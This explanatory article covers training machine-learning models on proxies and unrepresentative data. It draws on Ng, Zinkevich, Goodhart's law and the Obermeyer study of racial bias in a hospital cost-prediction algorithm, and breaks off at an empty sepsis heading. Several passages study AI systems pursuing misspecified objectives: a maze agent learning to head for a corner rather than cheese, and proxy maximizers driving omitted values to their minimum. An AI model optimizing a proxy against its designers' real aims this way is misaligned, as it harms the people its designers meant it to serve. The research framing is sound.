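# Training and testing a model on the real objective and on data from the setting of use

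## What does the advice say?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives a rule from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Whoever builds such a system has to decide what the examples record, where they come from and which number to judge the rule by. A common piece of practical advice covers these decisions. The advice is to train and score the model on the quantity you want, not on a stand-in that is easy to measure, and to use data that resemble what the model will meet in use. Teams can seldom follow either half exactly, and the two practitioners best known for giving the advice, Andrew Ng and Martin Zinkevich, write at length about when to settle for less.

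### How a model learns from examples

Google's developer guide *Framing an ML problem* gives the example of a video app whose makers want to recommend useful videos. Suppose they have a log of past visits in which each row describes a user and a video and records whether the user clicked. That record of a click (1) or no click (0) is the *label*. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns the description into a prediction, such as an 80 per cent chance of a click. Training compares the prediction with the label and applies a penalty, for example the square of the difference. If the user clicked, the penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and if the user scrolled past, it is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The average penalty over all the training examples is the *loss*. Google's *Supervised Learning* describes how training uses these differences to adjust the model gradually, and over many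 rounds the loss falls.

A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise them. Google's *Overfitting*, a lesson for beginners, shows a map of healthy and sick trees in a forest. A very wiggly boundary sorts all but two of the trees correctly, but it misclassifies many trees from a new batch. So teams hold some examples back from training and judge the model on those with a *metric*, a number for comparing models. A familiar metric is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. The metric is often different from the loss.

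*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a draft handbook for engineering teams, divides the examples into three sets. The learning algorithm runs on the *training set*. The team uses the *development set* (also called the dev set or validation set) to tune settings and choose between versions. It uses the *test set* to estimate how good the chosen version is, but not to make any decisions. This restriction matters because choosing between versions is a weak form of training. A team that tries a hundred versions on the same thousand pictures will tend to pick one that suits those pictures. The lesson on splitting data in Google's *Datasets* compares this to a teacher "teaching to the test", and recommends collecting fresh examples from time to time because the development and test sets become less reliable with repeated use.

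### From the goal to the loss

Usefulness is the *real objective* of the video app's makers, but the log doesn't record it and this procedure leaves it out. They need a *proxy*, a measurable quantity to use in its place, and every candidate that Google lists has a flaw. Clicks reward clickbait, watch time favours long videos, most users never press "like", and people sometimes share a video because they dislike it. Google advises picking the proxy with the fewest problems for the case at hand. Google's guide then gives a 20 per cent increase in the time users spend on the site as a sign that the whole app has succeeded, but this is another proxy, with much the same weakness as watch time.

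Some proxies are very good. In the lesson on labels in Google's *Datasets*, a company wants to mail helmet coupons to people who own bicycles. It has no record of ownership, but it knows who recently bought a bicycle. That is a good enough label for ownership, even though a few of those people were buying gifts.

The label is only the first stand-in for the real objective. The team next picks a metric to summarise how well the model predicts the label, and then a loss that training can lower. Either can fail to reflect the objective even when the label is exactly right. Google describes a model that predicts how many views a video will get, so that an app can store popular videos on faster machines. Videos with a forecast of 50 views or more go into an expensive store, those with a forecast between 30 and 50 into a cheap one, and those below 30 into neither. If a video ends up with 30 views,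 forecasts of 28 and 32 produce the same loss, but the app puts the video in the cheap store only if the forecast is 32.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe such a chain at a large American e-commerce firm, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. It hoped to keep its dealers by improving the "quality" of these leads. After some argument, the business side agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the data scientists asked for records of past decisions, but few dealers shared them. Credit scores seemed the next best option, though CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as rough ranges. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly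 improved a person's chances, so the data scientists tried to predict whether a lead's score was above 500. Near that threshold, the models did slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project.

Each step was reasonable given the one before, and most such chains probably grow this way. By the end, a business analyst was explaining the failure as the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, rather than the difficulty of saying what a good lead is. The case shows how substitution happens, but not how much harm it does, since the project stopped before there was a working model to send to dealers. Passi and Barocas point to a reason why the harm can stay hidden. If the same process labelled the training data and the test data, the score measures how well the model predicts the label and doesn't reveal errors in the label itself.

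*Optimizing things*, a blog post about movie recommenders, argues that a model can't be trained directly on the value of the company. Training on a quantity requires knowing how it changes when the model's parameters change. Company value depends on many outside events, and nobody can rerun history with a different model, so there is no way to compute that change. According to the post, a good proxy should correlate highly with the goal, allow comparisons between separate groups of users, be fast to measure, and have little noise. A loss such as squared error does very well on everything except the correlation. An A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares outcomes, is closer to the goal but may take two weeks to show which version won. Measures that track the goal more closely are usually less convenient to use.

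### From the users to the test set

The other chain starts from the *setting of use*: the users, inputs, tools and circumstances the model encounters after launch. It then runs through the data a team manages to collect, the training set and the test set. Suppose the video app's log comes from the only country where the app is available, and the company is about to launch in ten more. If the team splits the log at random, the test set will closely resemble the training set, and the score will be a good estimate of how the model does on more data like that in the log. Google's lesson on overfitting describes the test set as "a proxy for real-world data", and whether it is a good proxy depends on where the log came from.

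Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call the people a model is trained on the development population and the people it is used on the use population, and note that the two may differ. They distinguish this problem from the problem of proxies with an invented example. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces and collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but nothing changes. His labels are ratings that people gave, which are a proxy for actual qualification, and collecting more data only adds more of those ratings. The two problems therefore need separate remedies, and a team can solve one without solving the other.

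### Ng's cat pictures

People most often illustrate the second half of the advice with a story from Ng. A team wants to find the cat pictures among those that users upload to its mobile app. It downloads pictures of cats and of other things from websites, puts 70 per cent in the training set and 30 per cent in the test set, and builds a detector that does well on both. The detector does badly in the app because users take their pictures with phones, and these are blurrier, worse lit and lower in resolution than the pictures from websites.

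The test set did not reveal the problem because it came from the same websites. Ng therefore advises choosing dev and test sets that reflect the "data you expect to get in the future" and want to do well on, regardless of what data are already available. A team with no users yet can ask friends to photograph cats with their phones. The dev and test sets should also match each other. If a company tunes its detector on pictures from the United States and India, then gets a poor result on pictures from China and everywhere else, it cannot tell whether the team tuned too closely to the dev set, the test pictures are harder, or they are just different.

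Ng allows the training set to differ from the dev and test sets. Suppose the app now has 10,000 pictures from users and the team has 200,000 from websites. If the team shuffled them all together, about 95 per cent of the test set would be website pictures, so the team would again be testing mostly on the wrong kind of picture. Ng would put 5,000 of the users' pictures into the dev and test sets, and train on the other 5,000 plus all 200,000 from the web. With a large neural network the extra pictures will probably help, because a picture of a cat should be labelled "cat" whichever source it comes from. But adding Detroit house sales would make a model worse at predicting New York prices if size were its only input, because a house of a given size costs far more in New York.

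Ng recommends using a single-number metric so that a team can rank its versions at a glance. If several things matter, he recommends choosing one to improve and setting limits on the others. For example, suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 90, 92 and 95 per cent and running times of 80, 95 and 1,500 milliseconds. A team that can tolerate 100 milliseconds would choose the second, because it is the most accurate one within that limit.

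Sometimes classifier A scores higher than classifier B even though the team can see that B is better for the product. Ng gives three possible causes. First, the test pictures may no longer look like the users' pictures, for instance if the team collected pictures of adult cats and users upload a lot of kittens. The team should then collect new test pictures. Second, the team may have tuned for so long on one dev set that A fits that set's peculiarities, in which case the team needs a fresh dev set. Third, the metric may measure the wrong thing. If A is more accurate but occasionally lets a pornographic picture through, accuracy doesn't reflect how much users care about that error, and the team should switch to a metric that penalizes it heavily.

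### Zinkevich's rules

Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning* collects 43 rules from engineering practice at Google, five of which concern the first half of the advice. In its slightly different vocabulary, an "objective" is the number the algorithm optimises, and the "true" objective is what the team ultimately wants.

Rule 39 includes a story about Alice, an engineer working on a model that predicts whether people will install an app. She gives the model a new input, and its loss falls. In a live experiment, the install rate rises too. But at the launch meeting, someone points out that the number of daily active users, which the company also cares about, has dropped by 5 per cent, and the team decides not to launch.

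In Rule 25, Zinkevich advises that if an app uses predicted clicks to rank documents, the quality of the ranking matters more than the accuracy of the predictions. He expects the two to agree most of the time and to disagree mainly over small gains. If they disagree often, the team should revisit what it is optimising. Under Rule 38, engineers should stop adding features to a model once the mismatch between its objective and the product's goals has become the real obstacle.

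The advice so far is familiar, but Rules 12 and 13 depart from it. In Rule 12, Zinkevich tells teams not to overthink the choice of objective, because nearly every measure rises together early in a project. Optimising a site for clicks, for example, will probably also increase the time users spend on it. In Rule 13, he recommends a first objective that is simple, observable and attributable to something the system did, such as whether the user clicked a given link or downloaded a given item. He considers whether the user came back the next day useful to check before a launch, but a poor objective to train on at first. He advises against ever training on whether the user is happy. Zinkevich does support the second half of the advice, since other rules deal with keeping the data in training the same as the data in use.

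### The disagreement inside the advice

Neither writer tells a team to find the real objective before it starts. Ng asks for a first dev set and metric in less than a week. He thinks it is better to choose something imperfect quickly than to search for a long time, though mature products such as spam filters can justify months of work on better test data. An early metric helps because much of a system's progress comes from dozens of tiny gains. Nobody can notice accuracy rising from 95.0 to 95.1 per cent just by playing with the app, but a rough metric that the team can check every hour will show those gains.

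Ng and Zinkevich disagree about what to do when the measure fails. Ng advises replacing it quickly with a better one, so that the team again has a single target. Zinkevich also has teams revise their objectives, but doubts that any single number can decide whether to launch. Team members often can't agree on the true objective, and Zinkevich even writes in Rule 13 that "there is often no 'true' objective". In Rule 39, Zinkevich imagines two systems, one with a million daily users that earns $4 million a day and another with two million daily users that earns $2 million a day. A team running either system would probably not switch to the other.

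That is evidence, but not proof, that the team has no consistent goal. Zinkevich attributes the behavior to risk, since forecasts of how a change will move the numbers may be wrong, and so a team keeps what it has. A company could know exactly what it wants, such as to be thriving in five years, and still behave this way because it cannot measure that goal. The point about colleagues who disagree is harder to answer. If half the team wants revenue and the other half wants users, nobody can "train on the real objective" until they agree on what it is.

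The advice is still current for language models, the systems behind chatbots. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* tells developers to write tests that reflect real-world use and warns against relying only on academic metrics such as BLEU, which scores a translation by how much of its wording matches a reference translation.

The advice rests on two claims that evidence can test. The first is that a model trained or selected on a proxy achieves less of the real objective than it would have with a closer measure. If Rule 12 is right, this shortfall should be small early in a project and grow later. The second is that a model built on data from elsewhere does worse in its setting of use than one built on data from that setting. Ng's example of the cat pictures suggests that this holds much more firmly for test data than for training data. Closer measures are often slow and noisy, and data from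 the right setting are often scarce, so a fair test of either claim compares against what the team could actually have had instead.

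## Why does a proxy, or data from elsewhere, produce a different model?

Training lowers the average loss on stored examples. The team wants something else to be low, namely the average real cost over the cases the model meets in use. Write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and f(x; θ) for its prediction on a case x. The two quantities are then:

- Real cost = the average of cost(f(x; θ), z) over the cases met in use, where z is the outcome that matters.
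- Training loss = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the n training examples, where yᵢ is the label of example i.

A training algorithm that works perfectly returns the θ with the lowest training loss. That θ does not necessarily have the lowest real cost, because the formula for training loss uses the loss in place of the cost, training examples in place of the cases that arise in use, and the label in place of the outcome.

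When a model performs poorly, engineers usually try more data or a richer model, meaning one that can represent more complicated rules. More examples of the same kind fix overfitting, because they bring the training loss closer to its average over an endless supply of such examples. They can't fix a wrong loss or a wrong label, since the endless supply would have the same fault. A richer model wouldn't have helped in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example either, since it would only have learned the raters' habits more exactly. When the loss and labels are right but the cases come from the wrong setting, a rich enough model can sometimes learn a rule that holds everywhere, and then it matters much less where the examples came from.

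### The wrong loss

Suppose a shop orders stock before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. Each unit it runs short costs $9 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs $1. The shop trains a forecasting model to minimize squared error. The mean demand is the forecast with the lowest average squared error, so the model forecasts 50 and the shop stocks 50. On average, the shop will be 12.5 units short and have 12.5 units left over, which costs $9 × 12.5 + $1 × 12.5 = $125.

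If the shop stocks q units, one more unit saves $9 if demand exceeds q, which has probability (100 − q)/100, and wastes $1 otherwise. Adding a unit is worthwhile as long as 9 × (100 − q) is greater than q, so the best order is 90. With that order, the shop is short by an average of half a unit and has an average of 40.5 units left over, so the average cost is $45. A forecast of 90 has almost three times the average squared error of a forecast of 50, but it costs the shop little more than a third as much.

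A longer sales history would only make the estimate of 50 more precise. A model that also used the weather could forecast each day's mean demand better, which would save some money, but the shop would still stock the mean every day. One remedy is to train the model on a loss that penalises forecasts that are too low nine times as heavily as forecasts that are too high, which leads to a forecast of 90. Some methods go further and train on the cost of the decision itself. The other remedy is to train the model to predict the probability of every level of demand, so that the shop can calculate the best order from those probabilities.

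### When a convenient loss is good enough

Most losses in everyday use are proxies for the real objective, and many do no harm. Suppose the real objective of a spam filter is to misclassify as few emails as possible. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, because a small change to the model's parameters usually leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm can't tell which way to adjust them. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth *surrogate loss*. One example is the exponential loss, e^(−ys), where y is +1 for spam and −1 for other mail, and s is the model's score, which is positive when the model classifies the email as spam.

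Suppose 70 per cent of emails that fit a certain description are spam. The average loss on them is 0.7e^(−s) + 0.3e^(s), which is lowest at a score of s = 0.42, where it is about 0.92. This score is positive, so the filter correctly calls these emails spam. If the score had to be zero or negative, the average loss could not go below 1. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) call a loss *classification-calibrated* if forcing the wrong decision always raises the lowest possible average loss, for every probability other than exactly 50 per cent. They prove that, with such a loss, the closer a model's average loss is to the lowest possible, the closer its error rate must be to the lowest possible.

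The bound is loose until the loss is very close to its minimum. For the exponential loss, a model whose average loss is 0.02 above the minimum may have an error rate up to 20 percentage points higher than the best classifier's. At 0.0002 above the minimum, the figure is 2 points. The analysis also assumes that the model can represent any rule. A restricted model, such as one that must separate spam from other mail with a straight line, may lower its surrogate loss by scoring the easy emails more confidently while misclassifying more of the borderline ones. The guarantee applies to the error rate, which counts every mistake equally. If losing a real email is nine times as bad as letting spam through, the filter needs a different loss or a different cut-off.

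Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, gave a stricter rule in his textbooks of the 1990s: someone with limited information should solve the problem at hand directly, without first solving a more general one. For the shop, the general problem is to predict the probability of every level of demand, and the problem at hand is to find the best order. A small sales record may be enough to find the best order but not to predict all the probabilities. However, if the cost of running short falls from $9 to $4, the best order falls from 90 to 80. A shop that knows the probabilities can recalculate, but a shop that trained a model only to find the best order has to train again. The rule seems strongest where data are scarce and the costs are stable.

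### The wrong cases

Now suppose the loss and the labels are both right. The true relationship is y = x², and a team fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of about 0.0056. The team then uses this line on inputs between 1 and 2. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the correct value is 4. Its mean squared error over the new range is about 1.34, roughly 240 times as high. A line fitted to the new range (y = 3x − 13/6) would also have an error of 0.0056, so the new range is no harder to fit. Testing on examples held back from the original range would not have revealed the problem, just as testing on pictures from websites did not in Ng's cat story. A quadratic fitted to either range recovers y = x² and has no error on either.

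Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for a given input stays the same. Ng's cat pictures roughly fit this description, but his house prices from two cities don't.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) analysed a correction now called *importance weighting*. Each training example is weighted by how common such inputs are in use, divided by how common they are in the training data. Suppose 90 per cent of the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 10 per cent between 1 and 2, while in use they all lie between 1 and 2. An ordinary straight line fitted to the training data has an error of about 0.29 in use. The weights are 0 for the lower range and 10 for the upper one. With plenty of data, they bring the line's error back down to 0.0056, while the quadratic does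 not need them.

Shimodaira proved this contrast in general. If the model family doesn't contain the true relationship, weighting gives the best model for the setting of use once there are enough data. If it does, unweighted training is best. Tian (2024) explains this briefly in *Lecture 3*. The true rule has the lowest expected loss at every input, so it also has the lowest average loss under any mix of inputs. A straight line can't match a curved relationship everywhere, so the mix of inputs determines where it fits well.

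Weighting has drawbacks even where it helps. In the example, nine-tenths of the data have no influence, and any noise in the remaining tenth has ten times the influence it would otherwise have. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites findings that large weights make predictions unreliable, and that this problem can grow sharply with the number of input variables. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, for example, a weight of 100 becomes 10. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) still builds on this method. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains that covariate shift also biases an ordinary validation score, and that weighting the validation errors in the same way corrects the bias.

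Weighting could not have fixed the first line, which was fitted only to inputs between 0 and 1, because there were no examples from the upper range to weight more heavily. Where there are no training data, predictions depend entirely on assumptions. The quadratic did well in the upper range because the chosen family happened to contain the true function. The training data could not have confirmed that choice, since a curve that follows x² up to 1 and then stays flat would have fitted every example just as well.

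Large neural networks can represent so many rules that they should behave more like the quadratic than the line. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, analyzed this idea mathematically for kernel ridge regression, a method that can be as rigid as a straight line or extremely flexible. With enough data, the method settles on the best approximation in its family of rules for the weights used in training. If the family contains the true rule, all weightings lead to the same answer. Otherwise even a very flexible model ends up tuned to the training inputs, but this matters less as the family gets closer to the true rule. This fits Ng's advice that a large network can safely be trained on 200,000 pictures from the web. Gogolashvili and colleagues also describe an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting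 affected a neural network early in training but mattered less and less as training continued.

A more flexible model doesn't help when two rules score about equally well on the training cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns almost as much as "go to the cheese". Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of the mazes, rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always heads for the corner can meet that standard, but it will fail in a setting where the cheese is usually somewhere else. Their theorem shows that this can happen, though which rule a real system learns will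 depend on the learning method. With ten times as many mazes from the same source, the cheese would still be in the corner in 99 per cent of them. They propose repeatedly choosing training mazes in which the current mouse's reward falls furthest short of the best possible.

In all these examples, the setting of use stays the same while the model changes. When a model's actions affect which cases it receives next, those cases can become less like its training data with each step.

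### Picking the best score

Teams also use proxies to choose between options, such as a hundred versions of a model, and recommenders use them to choose between videos. Choosing by a proxy causes a separate loss, even when the proxy is right on average and the cases come from the setting of use.

Suppose the real values of 100 candidates follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of candidates between −1 and 1. The proxy is the real value plus independent noise with the same distribution. On average, the candidate with the highest proxy score will score about 3.5, but half of that will be noise, so the candidate's real value will be about 1.8. Choosing by real value instead would yield a candidate worth about 2.5 on average.

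A team can easily avoid expecting 3.5 and getting 1.8 by halving every score first. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest version of the problem and recommends "just use Bayes". But halving every score leaves the same candidate on top, so the team still gets 1.8 when it could have had 2.5. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. A candidate that scores 2 with very little noise can then be a better choice than one that scores 3 with a lot.

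The shortfall grows with the number of candidates searched, from about 0.5 with 10 to 0.7 with 100 and 1.1 with 10,000. This is roughly what one would expect from Zinkevich's Rule 12. The real value of the chosen candidate still rises, from 1.1 to 1.8 to 2.7, so a noisy proxy of this kind is always worth using if there is nothing better. With 100 candidates, halving the noise would raise the real value from 1.8 to 2.2, about as much as searching 1,000 candidates instead.

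This reassuring result depends on the noise following a bell curve, on which very large errors are extremely rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the "benign" case, in which the proxy becomes less and less useful for telling which of the top candidates is better, but the real value still goes up. If the noise has a heavy tail instead, so that an occasional error is enormous, an extremely high score is much more likely to come from one huge error than from a very good candidate. Earlier work, including *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the proxy further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form where the largest errors tend to fall on the worst candidates, and selecting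 harder drives the real value towards its minimum. A team can check how its proxy's largest errors are distributed only if it can sometimes measure the real objective.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

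*Regressional* Goodhart is the noise problem in the example of the 100 candidates. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, if a team judges options by the straight line fitted between 0 and 1 and picks those with the highest predictions, it will pick inputs beyond 1, where the line predicts worst. Selecting by a proxy can therefore cause a distribution shift, even if the proxy matched the goal well in the stored data. The relationship itself may also change, as when the wind gets too strong for the instrument that measures it.

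*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal. High marks are correlated with learning, but a teacher who only changes the marks doesn't help students learn. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when other people exploit the proxy for their own aims. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. Similarly, some video makers produce clickbait because a site rewards clicks.

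The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was writing about. The second objection looks right, since in the regressional case the relationship between score and value is the same before and after selection. This difference matters in practice because a correction based on past data still applies to regressional noise but can fail without warning in the other three cases.

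### What the proxy leaves out

Many proxies go wrong because they omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that maximises a proxy based on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up limited resources. In the paper's example, a content platform values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but its proxy includes only the first two. As the machine maximises the proxy, the total value rises at first and then falls.

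They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to an omitted attribute could have raised the proxy by going to a counted one. The harm depends on how low that level is. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, value is happiness plus beauty, the resource limit is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20, neither can fall below 0, and the proxy counts only happiness. The best state has 3.32 of each, totalling 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to happiness of 4.25 and beauty of 0. If beauty could fall to −100, the machine would take it there to gain another 0.07 of happiness.

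Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this last case. It assumes a condition called compactness, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee this condition. Under it, for any outcome, however bad, there is a floor for the omitted attribute low enough that maximising the proxy leads to a result at least as bad. This holds whichever algorithm does the maximising.

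Neth argues that the condition is too weak because compactness can hold whether or not the proxy does harm. With beauty's minimum at 0, a world that starts with 3 of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, but a world that starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25, and compactness holds in both. Neth argues that the condition is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that limits how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail under such a measure. Neth instead proposes requiring that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than they are now. This condition is much easier to compare with a real case, though it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

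Both arguments describe what happens in the long run and don't indicate when the decline begins, so a team that stops early may see only the gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the machine can hold the omitted attributes constant, and that regular updates to the proxy can keep value rising if the machine doesn't waste resources or move too fast. Neth replies that these repairs require measuring the features that were too hard to measure in the first place. This objection to the exact procedure is fair, but a team may notice that things are getting worse without being able to quantify them.

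A proxy can include every attribute people care about and still lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine a restaurant system whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction but weighs them wrongly. It ends up serving as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them. In another example, two trains approach a junction with four possible settings. The machine's values match people's exactly for three of the settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, a crash, and so chooses it. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist even under quite strict limits on average disagreement, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one. They expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would match human values well.

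## What happens when the recorded label is not the outcome that matters?

American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of the most widely used. They had the commercial algorithm's inputs, label and scores, together with data on the patients' later health, which outsiders seldom get.

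### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's doctor decided whether to enroll them.

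Cost looked like a sensible label because sicker people generally need and receive more care, insurers record every payment, and one aim of the programs is to save money. The Society of Actuaries also used cost when it compared ten leading algorithms in 2016, judging them by how well they predicted it.

The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm treated the two groups alike when judged by cost. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5 per cent they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. Counting the patients above the automatic threshold would also have suggested no bias against Black patients, who made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold.

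Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap between Black and White patients when they compared the scores with health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

The cause was that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. So if a Black patient and a White patient have the same predicted cost, the Black patient is usually sicker, and predicting cost more accurately would not change that. The paper suggests several reasons for the gap in spending, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

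To see how this affected the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) gave 46.5 per cent as the share an unbiased algorithm would select. But the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not available to any algorithm in advance. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a better label would achieve, although it is a good measure of how unequal the threshold was.

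### Three labels for the same patients

In a separate experiment on the choice of label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest. The middle columns give their share of all patients' costs and conditions.

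| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on total cost and the model trained on chronic conditions differ by only half a point on avoidable costs, but the Black share of the selected group is nearly twice as high under the chronic-conditions model. In a population of 10,000, each model would pick 300 people, of whom about 42 would be Black under the total-cost label and about 80 under the chronic-conditions label. At least 38 places would go to different people. The score hardly changes because it adds up avoidable costs regardless of who incurs them, and the people who lose places have a similar total to the people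 who gain them.

The patients picked by the chronic-conditions model had about 40 per cent more active conditions than those picked by the total-cost model, a difference that Obermeyer and colleagues understate when they describe the three models' performance as "notably similar". A team would have noticed this difference without looking at race if it had scored its models on health. Scoring them on cost, as the industry did, would have led it to choose the total-cost model.

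The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of people according to their predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2 per cent. That group would also have had 7.6 per cent of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3 per cent for the patients who enrolled.

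### After the study

The algorithm's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

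Since only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. But some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the researchers measured the gap in terms of health. The comparison used stored records, so it doesn't show whether any patient got better care.

The day after the study appeared, two New York State regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Cost prediction remains common elsewhere. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, uses predicted spending to adjust its payments to private health plans, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*. The predictions are based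 on historical data, so past disparities in access can affect new payments.

More recent work has looked for ways to identify a bad label before anyone uses the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three kinds of label using a measure of how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed clearly between Black and White patients (by 0.47) when the label was total cost, but not detectably when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed between racial groups under every label.

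### Labels that record what doctors did

Like a medical bill, a recorded diagnosis depends partly on the care a patient receives. A stroke enters the records only if the patient goes to a hospital, a doctor investigates, and someone enters the right code. In 2017 Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model to predict strokes among emergency patients. A previous stroke was a strong predictor, but so were accidental injuries and screening for colon cancer. These are more plausibly signs that a person uses a lot of health care than causes of stroke, and doctors are more likely to find a stroke in someone who uses a lot of care. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to examine would favour the people doctors already examine most.

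In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide based on work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report that wrong labels caused the bias they found far more often than unrepresentative data did. In one of their examples, a clinic wants to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its records of missed appointments also include patients who had no way of getting there. In another, radiologists who grade arthritis from knee X-rays miss some causes of pain that affect underserved groups.

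They also studied emergency triage, in which nurses rank patients partly by how many resources each will probably use. Resource use varies with race and insurance, even among equally urgent cases. The team therefore asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would never want to miss, then defined those conditions using diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. By that measure, the existing ranking identified critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

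### The Epic sepsis model

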